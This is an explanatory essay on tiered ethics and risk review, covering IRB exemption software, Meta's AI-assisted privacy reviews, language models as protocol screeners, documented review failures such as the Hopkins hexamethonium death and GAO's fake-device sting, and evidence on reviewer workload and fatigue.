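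They do report one clearly dangerous gap, which is that the wizard did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, in studies that collected identifying data. It could have missed the criminologist's survey. The revised version asks about drugs and alcohol, explicit sexual behaviour, mental illness, crime, immigration status and personal finances, and refers such studies to the IRB if they also collect identifiers. One advantage of software is that a single new question changes how the program treats every later applicant, but until somebody finds the gap, the program makes the same mistake every time.

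The developers also moved the disqualifying questions to the beginning and limited the wizard to a few kinds of research, including surveys, interviews and classroom studies. In one demonstration, an investigator learned within four minutes that a project was ineligible. That saves time, but an applicant who learns which answer disqualified the project can also go back and try another. The wizard tracks the studies it processes, so an IRB could look for applicants who do this.

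The pilot is probably weak evidence about that temptation, because the IRBs reviewed every study independently and investigators had little to gain from a convenient answer. They have more to gain when the program's decision counts. Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) can certify simple projects such as anonymous surveys and taste tests of ordinary food, and the researcher may start once the certification arrives by email. If the program can't certify a study, the researcher submits a regular application.

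Some teams use software to decide whether a project falls under the research rules at all. In *Incorporating a Veteran's lived and living expertise of sex work*, a Veterans Affairs team in San Francisco reports using an electronic aid to classify a training project for clinicians as quality improvement. The team therefore did not submit it to an IRB. The classification may well have been correct, but an error at this stage would be especially hard to find because the IRB might never learn that the project existed.

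### Meta's automated risk review

Meta uses a similar arrangement for product launches. The Federal Trade Commission has overseen the company's handling of personal data since 2012, so its products have to go through privacy reviews. Human reviewers used to do nearly all of this work, and a feature could not launch until they approved it.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes Meta's new process for assessing risk. The product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and lists requirements. The team then verifies that it has met them before launch. People review a project in some cases, such as when it involves a new kind of risk or the team wants more feedback, but the team decides whether to involve them. According to the documents,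 Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", kept human experts for novel and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. It gave a fuller statement to Burleigh (2025) for *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, saying technology adds consistency and predictability. It neither confirmed nor denied the details of NPR's report. Meta's defence is the usual argument for tiered review. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, though she also wanted people to check the systems.

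Former staff doubted that product teams would recognise the dangerous changes. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not evaluate them mainly on privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He thought there was room to streamline reviews but objected to how far Meta might go. An anonymous former executive said that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk.

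The two sides disagree mainly about who decides that a change is low risk. NPR's documents showed Meta considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. That doesn't necessarily contradict the company, since even a product for teenagers has trivial updates. But if the team that wants to launch a feature both answers the review questions and decides whether to request human review, its "low risk" rating may partly reflect its wish to launch. Krieger's argument about incentives is persuasive here, but it is a prediction, and he had left before the new process began.

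In March 2026 Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, published a different description in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Protti wrote that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that AI fills in forms, finds relevant legal requirements and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases the AI makes a "first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. Finding a problem before the code is finished helps because it is easier to fix then and nobody has yet promised a launch date.

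The system is much safer than NPR's account implied if an expert checks every decision before launch, but close to what NPR described if experts check only one in a hundred. Protti does not say what share of decisions experts check or how often they overturn the AI's answer. If Meta ran 20,000 reviews a year and left 90 percent to software, missing a harmful feature in even one of every thousand automated decisions would mean 18 harmful launches a year.

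Later reporting concerns other parts of the company. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs after its AI agents underdelivered. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees complained in November that AI content moderation missed nuance and wrongly removed posts, while Meta said its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Deciding whether to remove a post is a different job from deciding whether a feature is safe to launch, so the complaints and figures are weak evidence about risk review. The figures do show that Meta can publish a comparison with human reviewers when it has one.

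### Language models as sorters

A language model can read a whole protocol, so it might notice a postcode question that the applicant forgot to mention on the form. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that supporters hope such models will catch errors and omissions and leave people more time for ethical questions, while critics fear over-reliance and bias. Some researchers also suggest using AI to assess whether a study is eligible for expedited review (*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, 2025). ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* describes another study, in which AI tools gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review but the investigators still wanted people to check the output.

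The available accuracy figures mostly measure how well models find information in documents. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, asked two OpenAI models to extract information from Japanese research documents, ten times for each task. GPT-4o extracted the research design and the participants' risks and benefits correctly every time, and the objectives and background in 80 percent of trials. The older GPT-4 extracted the objectives and background correctly in 30 percent. One person graded the answers, and the team did not compare them with a human IRB's assessment or test whether the models could judge a study.

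The instructions also affected the results. GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten trials when given detailed instructions, but between three and eight when given standard ones. A company that uses a model to sort features would have to test the model and its instructions together, and retest them whenever either changed.

Two other studies looked at documents for participants. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* used 32 standard queries to check the information sheets from six clinical trial applications, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, GPT-4.1 at its best setting correctly identified what consent forms allowed about 82 percent of the time. If a tier depended on three answers of that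 quality, and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 54 percent of the time.

These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably read the same documents better. But none of these studies measured how often a model puts a risky study in too light a tier, and switching to a newer model doesn't supply that measurement.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of safety

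Running a sorting program on old cases and counting how often it agrees with the people who decided them is a reasonable test of whether it can replace those people without changing much. But because the old decisions contain errors, agreement with them is weak evidence that harmful proposals get a proper review.

Imagine 1,000 past proposals, ten of them harmful. Human sorters put 900 in the light tier and 100 in full review, and five of the harmful ones ended up in the light tier. Three programs then sort the same cases:

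| What the program does | Agreement with people | Harmful proposals in the light tier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copies every human decision | 100% | 5 |
| Puts everything in the light tier | 90% | 10 |
| Copies people, but moves 50 light cases to full review, including the five harmful ones | 95% | 0 |

The program with perfect agreement misses every harmful proposal that the human reviewers missed. The program that catches every harmful proposal has a lower agreement score, because each one the humans missed counts as a disagreement. It also sends 45 harmless proposals to full review. The agreement score can't show whether that extra review is worthwhile, because it counts an unnecessary afternoon of review and a missed disaster equally.

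People and programs may also agree because both relied on the same misleading description. A tired reviewer and a language model could both approve the feature that "removes one click from the reply flow" without further scrutiny.

A better test is to pick some lightly reviewed cases at random, called an audit sample, and give them a full review afterwards. Hall and colleagues did part of this when they went back to the exempt protocols, although they checked them against the rules and did not look for harm. Meta's audits could be informative too if the auditors test the feature itself. For example, trying to make the email assistant write to a stranger might reveal something the questionnaire left out, while rereading the questionnaire and agreeing with the program would teach them little about the feature.

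## What is known about harms that review missed

Giving some lightly reviewed cases a full review afterwards can reveal cases that were wrongly sent to light review, but only if full review is good at finding harm. There is little evidence on whether it is.

### What researchers and regulators have measured

In 2011 Abbott and Grady published a systematic review of the research on American IRBs. GAO cites it and three other reviews to support the point that nobody has a validated measure of how well an IRB protects people.

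One of those reviews, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015), looked beyond the United States and found 198 English-language studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014. About three-quarters examined administrative processes, such as how many days an approval took. Only seven studied research participants. None was a controlled trial, in which similar proposals would be assigned to either full or lighter review and the outcomes for participants compared.

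A British team followed up the projects that a single committee approved between 1970 and 1978. It found that 43 percent had finished, 20 percent had been abandoned and 26 percent were still going. These figures don't show whether anyone was hurt, but measuring harm would need the same sort of follow-up.

*Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (2023) still reports "little to no published data to assess the outcomes of board reviews". *Flying Blind* (2024) reports that interviews consistently show IRB members do not assess scientific merit systematically. Some admit that they ignore it, and others feel unqualified to judge it. This is worrying because a badly designed study may expose people to risk without producing useful knowledge.

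Two federal agencies oversee IRBs: OHRP, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covers research on drugs and medical devices. GAO reported in 2023 that neither had assessed whether reviews protect people, though it acknowledged that this is hard to assess. An IRB shares responsibility for participants with the researcher, the institution and the sponsor, so its own contribution is difficult to isolate. The agencies had considered a national database of adverse events, meaning medical problems that arise during a study, whatever their cause. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the data would be valid. Such data could mislead, because an IRB that approves cancer trials would record more deaths than one that approves surveys, even if it did its job better.

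FDA and OHRP inspect IRBs for compliance with the rules. FDA found the most serious class of violation in 4 percent of its inspections between 2010 and 2021. OHRP found at least one violation by the IRB in 52 percent of its routine inspections, but it inspects fewer than 1 percent of its IRBs each year. FDA's warning letters and restrictions most often concerned poor meeting minutes and missing written procedures. A committee that keeps good minutes may also review carefully, but checking the minutes does not test how well it reviews.

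GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to find a better measure. The agencies asked the health secretary's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP). SACHRP (2023) recommended more money for inspections, peer review and training in the short term, but acknowledged that all of these are "proxies for quality and effectiveness". It also called for grants to work out how to measure quality and effectiveness directly. GAO still lists its recommendation as only partially addressed, and the agencies' latest update is from June 2024.

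The effort has since lost people who might have continued it. The department terminated the advisory committee in March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. In July it dismissed Molly Klote, who had directed OHRP for six months. She had just arranged funding for someone to study parts of the revised federal rule, according to *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025).

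That leaves individual cases, which can show how a harm got past a committee but not how often it happens.

### A volunteer's death at Johns Hopkins

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for a study of how the lungs respond to a mild, induced asthma attack. Researchers at Johns Hopkins had her inhale hexamethonium. Doctors had used it to treat high blood pressure in the 1950s, but the FDA withdrew its approval in 1972 and had never approved it for inhalation, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. Roche's lungs showed serious abnormalities within a day, and she died within a month.

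An OHRP team visited Hopkins that July, interviewed 21 IRB members, read the files of more than 60 studies and listened to recordings of two meetings. The day after the visit ended, OHRP (2001) suspended federally supported research on people across the university's medical institutions. Its letter to Hopkins sets out several separate failures.

One concerned the tier of review. The study did not qualify for expedited review and should have gone to a meeting of the full committee, but it never did. OHRP found that the Hopkins IRBs handled most new studies that needed a meeting the same way, and that members neither heard a presentation of these studies nor discussed them individually. The medical school's IRBs had not yet produced minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP suspected that the volume of research had overwhelmed them.

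This counts as a sorting miss, although nothing in the letter suggests that anybody judged the study to be low risk. Hopkins had in effect stopped using full review, its heaviest tier, for most new studies. Even if the study had been correctly marked for full review, it would still have gone ahead without a discussion. A company could check for this problem by comparing the number of features labelled for full review with the number its panel discussed.

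A separate failure was that neither the researchers nor the IRB found the published literature linking hexamethonium to lung damage. Accounts differ on how hard it was to find. OHRP said that routine searches of the internet and of MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers, would have turned it up, as would recent textbooks on lung pathology. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the researchers searched PubMed, which includes MEDLINE, and one current textbook, and found no warning in either, though other databases and older textbooks contained one. The researchers may have used the wrong search terms. Holding a meeting would not have uncovered the literature unless somebody there had looked for it. Hopkins told OHRP that the IRB had relied on information from an investigator it knew to be experienced.

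The IRB could have stopped the study without finding those papers, though. It had too little information about the drug's source and purity, and did not know that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only. It had not asked for animal data on inhaling the drug. The researchers had cited four earlier studies as evidence of safety, but these covered only 20 people in total. With so few people, the true rate of serious reactions could have been as high as about 14 percent even if none had occurred (95 percent confidence limit). Two volunteers in one of the studies, from 1978, had in fact reacted badly, but the investigators in that study did not think the drug was responsible and left the reactions out of the published paper.

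The most useful question for the IRB was probably how many people had inhaled the drug and what happened to them afterwards. Hopkins's investigation concluded that there was not enough evidence for the IRB to be confident that the drug was safe. A full meeting would have given more people the chance to ask, including at least one member from outside science. That might have saved Roche, but the full committee could have trusted an experienced colleague just as easily as a subcommittee could.

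Other things went wrong after the approval. The first volunteer to inhale the drug had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers did not promptly report these symptoms and gave the drug to others before they had cleared. They also changed how they prepared and delivered the drug without asking the IRB. Better sorting would not have prevented any of these failures, and a better initial review might not have either.

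Hopkins protested that tens of thousands of people had taken part in its research and that Roche was the only one who had died. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of those people were probably in studies that could not have killed anyone, even if an IRB had reviewed them carelessly. Judging the reviews would require knowing how the dangerous studies turned out and how many participants were injured but survived.

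OHRP also wrote that the chairs, members and staff of the IRBs had shown "a sincere commitment to the protection of human subjects". This is probably true, since OHRP had no reason to flatter them in a letter suspending their institution's research. Even so, the Hopkins reviewers let most new studies through without discussing them.

### A fictitious device and three real boards

Full review can also fail when it takes place. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes a test that GAO investigators ran between January 2008 and March 2009. They invented a medical device company, a researcher and a device, and asked three independent IRBs to approve a trial. The device, which was supposed to help women heal after surgery, matched several of FDA's own examples of "significant risk" devices, which could seriously endanger a participant.

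Two of the boards saw the danger. A manager at one worried that the device could cause infection or even sepsis, and an employee called the proposal "junk". A member of the other, who said he had 15 years' experience there, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The remaining board gave the proposal a full review and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It asked the company to simplify the consent form to a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the trial by seven votes to none.

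The review missed the device's risks. According to the minutes, the board did not assess them because it accepted the fake company's claim that FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board worked on the wording of the consent form instead. Nobody checked FDA's public database, which would have shown no such clearance.

One of the other two boards noticed that the proposal mentioned animal tests and asked for the results. The other asked for a diagram of the surgical incisions. GAO's investigators had neither the results nor the expertise to fake them, so they withdrew. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's counterfeit medical licence, which suggests that the two cautious boards succeeded by examining the science rather than by detecting the fraud.

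The same shortcut could easily appear in a company. A team might write "Legal approved this in March" when Legal had approved an earlier version of the email assistant, which could only write drafts. If the form required a link to the earlier decision, a reviewer who opened it would find the mistake in a minute.

GAO's test doesn't establish what share of IRBs would approve a dangerous device. One of the three boards failed, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. GAO also picked boards that seemed to ask for less paperwork at the start, and these may be more lenient than most. And it tested them with deliberate fraud, which few real applicants attempt.

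The board that approved the device had also approved trials of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies, and more than 70 research organisations had named it in their formal commitments to the health department. According to GAO, it later agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and then closed.

GAO's test harmed nobody, but Kutz also describes a 2002 trial of an antipsychotic drug at a Texas research centre, in which a 47-year-old man died after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and kidney failure. As with hexamethonium, information about the risks was already available. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the IRB had failed to make sure that participants were told about them at the start.

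GAO also set up its own IRB, which had a website and a mailbox but no medical expertise, and advertised "Fast Approval!" One real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, hoping to add a clinic to the trial, and five others made enquiries. Applicants who can choose their reviewer have a reason to prefer a quick one, and a dangerous proposal needs approval from only one reviewer to go ahead. These six companies, however, may simply have wanted prompt service.

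### Two experiments that committees did not stop

Some projects cause trouble because no committee has authority over them. The best-known example is a Facebook experiment published in 2014. Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some users' news feeds and then examined what those users wrote. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. The experiment caused an outcry, mainly because users had agreed only to the site's ordinary terms of service and no outside body had reviewed the ethics.

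Jeffrey Hancock, a Cornell professor, co-wrote the paper, so Cornell's IRB might have been expected to review the experiment. The IRB decided it did not need to, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only the results, according to a Cornell statement reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014). The journal's editor noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rule, but said the way it had collected the data was still a matter of concern, according to CBS News' *Journal responds after controversial Facebook emotion study*.

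Both explanations may be correct under the rules. Cornell reviewed research that its own staff carried out, and Facebook did not have to ask anyone. No one had a duty to judge the experiment's risk, so this was not a case of a reviewer misjudging it. The measured effect was small, and the main complaint was about consent, not injury. But a much more harmful experiment could have gone unreviewed for the same reason. So could an agentic feature that one company builds on another company's model, if each company assumes the other has checked what the feature can do.

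In the more recent case, an ethics committee did look at the project. In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich brought four proposed studies to a faculty committee. One would test whether AI bots could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against.

The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

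The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The researchers did not tell the forum's users about it and broke the forum's ban on AI bots. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes more than a thousand comments, some written in the voice of an invented sexual assault survivor or trauma counsellor.

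The committee had considered arguments based on people's values, but the researchers then switched to replies tailored to each user's apparent age, race, gender, politics and location, and never sought approval for the change, according to Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’*.

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also had a scientific reason for secrecy, since people who know they may be arguing with a bot will probably behave differently. They later apologised. The university told the forum's moderators that the risks were minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that participants must hear about a study's risks even when those risks are low. Her objection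 is persuasive here because people on a debating forum had given their time and personal stories to what they thought were other people.

More thorough reading would probably have done little to prevent this. The committee had identified the main problems months in advance, and its advice would have dealt with most of them, but it couldn't make anyone follow that advice, and it is unclear who could have. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher began the experiment only after leaving in September 2024, and that responsibility therefore lies with the researchers. But Retraction Watch reports that the university also gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

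The committee has promised a stricter process and says it will coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Talking to the communities is a good idea, since they would have objected at once. Stricter review will make less difference if researchers can still ignore the result. A company's safety panel would have the same problem if product managers were free to launch against its advice.

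### Counting device recalls by approval route

There seems to be a count of failures for medical devices, but not for ethics committees. When a device proves faulty or dangerous, its maker may recall it to repair it or take it off the market. An investigator can then look up how the device got on to the market.

The United States reviews medical devices through a lighter route, known as 510(k), and a more stringent one, premarket approval. Under 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A device that works differently can still qualify if the manufacturer shows that it is as safe and effective as the older one. GAO's fictitious company claimed to have used the 510(k) route.

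The obvious calculation is to take all recalls and work out what share went through each route. If most of the recalled devices took the lighter route, it is tempting to blame that route. These invented figures show why that would be a mistake:

| Route | Devices on the market | Devices recalled | Share of all recalls | Recall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lighter | 9,000 | 90 | 75% | 1% |
| Heavier | 1,000 | 30 | 25% | 3% |

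Three-quarters of the recalled devices went through the lighter review route, compared with nine-tenths of all devices. A device from the heavier route was therefore three times as likely to be recalled as one from the lighter route.

The recall rates in the table don't settle the matter either. They don't show that heavier review makes devices more dangerous, because regulators give riskier devices heavier review. Pacemakers might have a higher recall rate than thermometers even after the best possible review. Devices that have been on sale for longer have also had more time to fail. And a recall only happens if somebody notices the fault. Doctors are likely to notice when an implant stops working, but software that slightly underestimates the size of tumours might do so for years before anyone notices.

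Even a fair comparison of recall rates would not show whether closer review could have prevented the recalls. Suppose a supplier changes the battery in a heart monitor two years after launch, and the new battery overheats. The manufacturer recalls the monitor, and the recall counts against the review route the monitor took, even though no reviewer could have examined that battery before launch. If the original battery had overheated in the manufacturer's own tests before launch, a closer review might well have caught the fault. An investigator would have to read the recall files and work out what a reviewer could have known about each fault at the time.

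The most informative comparison would be between similar devices just on either side of the line between the routes. This may be hard to do for devices that use AI, because if nearly all of them take the lighter route, there are almost none on the other side to compare them with.

The study counts used to calculate violation rates can also be wrong. FDA and OHRP choose which IRBs to inspect partly by how many studies each one handles, but GAO found that some of the reported numbers were inaccurate. One organisation with eight IRBs had reported the combined total for all eight as the number for each. Violations per study, calculated from those figures, would have been about one-eighth of the true rate for its boards.

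A company that counts incidents by review tier will face the same problems. Most incidents will probably come from features in the light tier, because most features go through it. To tell whether features were sorted badly, the company would need to know how many went through each tier, how many people used them, and whether a full review would have found what went wrong.

### Does prior review protect anyone?

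A sceptic could argue that it would be better to let research start without prior review and to punish those who hurt people. Review takes up reviewers' time and delays researchers, and it may make patients wait longer for a useful treatment. After about five decades, nobody has shown that it prevents harm, and a regulator would refuse to approve a drug on that evidence. A volunteer in a Hopkins study died even though the institution had IRBs with committed members.

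Sceptics are right that we lack evidence that review prevents harm, but this tells us less than it seems to, because the effect would be very hard to detect. Suppose one unreviewed study in 1,000 seriously harms someone, and review cuts the rate to one in 2,000. A trial would need about 47,000 studies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large benefit. Half of the studies would also have to go unreviewed, which regulators are unlikely to permit. Nobody has run such a trial, and we would lack this evidence whether review worked well or did nothing.

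The main reply to the sceptic is that review prevents harm in ways that a count of rejected proposals would not show. A researcher who knows that a committee will read the proposal may never suggest the most dangerous version of the study. Another may add a safeguard after reading a question on the form about what will happen if a participant becomes ill.

In GAO's test, two boards asked questions that the fake company could not answer, so the company withdrew. One of those boards did vote to reject the proposal, but in a real case the questions alone might have been enough to stop it. The record would then have shown only an application that went no further, and a count of the board's rejections would not have included it.

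This reply could excuse almost any committee. Its defenders can say that a committee that rejects few proposals has taught researchers to behave, and that one that rejects many is vigilant. The claim about deterrence needs to be testable. It implies, for example, that proposals should get riskier when researchers learn that nobody will read them. The 2018 revision moved some studies into the exempt tier, so somebody could compare the safeguards in similar studies from before and after it. If the safeguards stayed the same, the case for deterrence would look weaker.

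Deterrence also fails when applicants can go elsewhere. The fake company failed to get approval from two boards but got it from a third. When GAO's investigators later told one of those two boards about the proposal, someone there asked whether any other board had approved it.

Punishment afterwards, the sceptic's alternative, works best when the victim knows about the harm and can identify who caused it. The men in the Tuskegee study didn't know that the researchers were withholding treatment. Most of the Reddit users could not have known they were arguing with software until the researchers told them. Somebody has to look for harms like these before the victims can complain. Punishment would also have come too late for Ellen Roche, who died after taking part in a study.

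Researchers could learn more without an enormous trial by giving IRBs mock proposals to see whether they spot the ethical problems, which is one of the methods GAO lists. GAO's own undercover test was similar, and its main weakness was that it included too few boards. If 100 randomly chosen boards failed at the same rate, the estimated failure rate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. Such a test would measure whether boards notice a planted danger, which is not quite the same as whether they protect people, but a board that cannot notice the danger is unlikely to protect people.

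The two sides disagree about where the benefit of review comes from, which affects how much a light tier can achieve. If most of the benefit comes from applicants preparing more carefully, a company can get much of it with only a demanding questionnaire and a real chance that somebody will read the answers. If most of it comes from reviewers finding what applicants missed, a light tier loses much of it. The Hopkins case supports the second view, since the researchers had prepared their proposal and still missed the danger. But it is only one case, and regulators don't write letters about studies that researchers improved before submitting them.

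## Reviewer workload and fatigue

Reviewers need time and attention to find what an applicant missed. When they lack either, people tend to blame "reviewer fatigue", a phrase that covers four different problems.

| Problem | Example from a software company | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Too many cases | Teams submit 110 features a month to a panel that can review 100 | More reviewers, or fewer submissions |
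| Too little time per case | The panel keeps up by giving each feature ten minutes | A minimum time for each review |
| Decline over a session | The panel asks fewer questions about the last feature of the afternoon than about the first | Shorter sessions |
| Lapses when problems are rare | After 300 harmless features, a reviewer skims past a harmful one | Seeded cases |

Complacency and rushing can occur separately. A rested reviewer with a whole day for each feature may still stop expecting to find anything wrong, and a panel that hires more people may still rush the last item before lunch. Seeded cases are made-up risky proposals submitted to test whether reviewers catch them.

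### Ninety-one items in two and a half hours

*Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (US health department inspector general, 1998) examined the latest IRB meetings at six academic health centres with large research programmes. The meetings typically lasted about two and a half hours, and the average agenda held 18 initial reviews, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments to approved studies and 21 reports of adverse events. That makes 91 items, with about 100 seconds for each.

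The average is a little unfair to the committees, because some items need almost no discussion. If a committee spent 30 seconds on each amendment, adverse-event report and expedited review, it would have about six minutes left for each of the 18 new studies. Members could also read the files beforehand, but six minutes is still a short time for 15 or 20 people to discuss a drug trial.

GAO's *Scientific Research* (1996) reported that some IRBs had so many studies to review that they could spend only one or two minutes on each. The FDA had found one IRB that reviewed as many as 200 proposals and ongoing studies at a single meeting.

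Having too many cases and having too little time for each are separate problems, but the first often causes the second. Initial reviews at the centres that the inspector general visited had risen by an average of 42 percent in five years, while staffing and budgets at many IRBs had stayed the same. If reviewers' total hours don't change, 42 percent more cases means about 30 percent less time for each.

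Many IRBs coped by assigning one or more members to read a study closely and summarise it for the rest. At some of them, the committee barely discussed a study unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. This is a sensible way to divide the reading, but it can mean that only one or two people review the study, even when it is meant to get a full review. If a company's panel worked this way, counting its members would overestimate how many people had examined the feature.

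Reviewers also saved time by neglecting studies they had already approved. At one meeting the investigators watched, the board approved several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. One member said he read the annual summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked nothing if none had. According to GAO, members and researchers also said that boards spent much of their meeting time on consent forms at the expense of research design. More than a decade later, the board that approved GAO's fictitious device also put consent forms ahead of research design.

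All these figures come from the 1990s, and the inspector general's come from large, busy centres, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary IRB today. The revised federal rule has since ended yearly re-review for most expedited studies, which should have shortened some agendas. The inspector general stressed that the report did not document widespread harm.

Some committees have lighter agendas. In a survey of Egyptian ethics committees, *Identifying structures, processes, resources and needs of research ethics committees in Egypt*, nine committees reported an average of 3.8 proposals per meeting, and meetings averaged two hours, or about half an hour per proposal. The survey did not test whether the extra time led to better decisions. Evidence on that question is easier to find for other kinds of reviewer, whose decisions are better recorded.

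### What less time does to patent examiners

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve legal protection. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million applications that the US Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts their time per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent.

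Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would have been misleading, because they differ in experience and perhaps in temperament. Some promotions reduced the time an examiner had for each application and others did not, which helped separate the effect of time from the other effects of promotion. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners probably did not just get better inventions.

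When patent examiners had less time, they searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the objections that take longest to prepare, and granted more patents. From the lowest to the highest grade in the comparison, the time allowed fell by about half and the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners spent an average of 19 hours on an application, so even reviews much longer than most IRB discussions can be too short.

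The extra grants seem to have happened because hurried examiners made mistakes, not because examiners with more time were too strict. Inventors who received patents from more hurried examiners were less likely to win protection for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, later challenges in the United States also suggest that the extra patents contain more mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in the costs of obtaining patents and fighting over them in court.

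A hurried examiner grants more patents, instead of just making more mistakes of every kind, because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who can't set out a reason to refuse must grant the patent.

Time pressure would probably push IRBs towards approval too, even though they formally have the opposite default, under which a study can't start until the IRB finds that it meets the criteria. Approving a study is often less work, especially in expedited review, where rejecting it or finding that it is higher risk takes extra steps. The effect is much less likely to be the same size, because an examiner works alone on a technical search, while an IRB shares the work among several people with different questions to answer.

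A company can change which decision is easiest for reviewers. Suppose reviewers of the email assistant had to write two sentences before approving it, one on the worst thing it could do and one on what would prevent that. A reviewer who had no time to find out what would prevent it could not honestly write the second sentence. The feature would then wait, the team would complain, and the company would at least learn that its reviewers are short of time.

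### Scrutiny late in the day

Reviewers may do worse as the day goes on even when they have enough time for every case. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of inspections of restaurants and other places that handle food. Inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day, or about 12 percent fewer at the fifth than at the first. They also cited about 5 percent fewer when an inspection might make them finish late, which may have more to do with wanting to go home than with fatigue.

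Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors were saving the cleaner kitchens for the afternoon and concluded that this did not explain the result. The published version of their work, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also finds that inspectors cited fewer violations after spending more time on inspections that day.

The best-known study of tired decision-makers, by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), is weaker evidence. It examined the rulings of eight judges who heard parole requests. As Ibanez and Toffel summarise it, the judges became more likely to refuse parole as they made more rulings in a day, and a food break reduced the effect. The proposed explanation was that making decisions is tiring and refusal is the easy choice because it leaves the prisoner where he is.

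Critics offered explanations that don't involve tiredness. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, often came last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later argued that granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch would end the session with a run of refusals. These objections make the study a poor basis for deciding how long a committee should sit, though the judges may well have been tired.

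The judges got harsher and the inspectors got more lenient, but in both jobs the less demanding decision became more common. A judge can refuse parole by leaving things as they are, while an inspector who reports a violation has to find it, check the standard and write it up. If tiredness affects an IRB in the same way, the result will depend on whether its members find it easier to approve a study or to send it back.

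The inspection study applies only partly to committees. Inspectors walk around kitchens and measure freezer temperatures, usually with nobody to take over when they get tired, while a committee member can sit quietly for ten minutes as a colleague asks the questions. But everybody at a meeting gets tired at the same time. At one meeting that lasted almost six hours, the inspector general's staff saw several members hurrying to finish.

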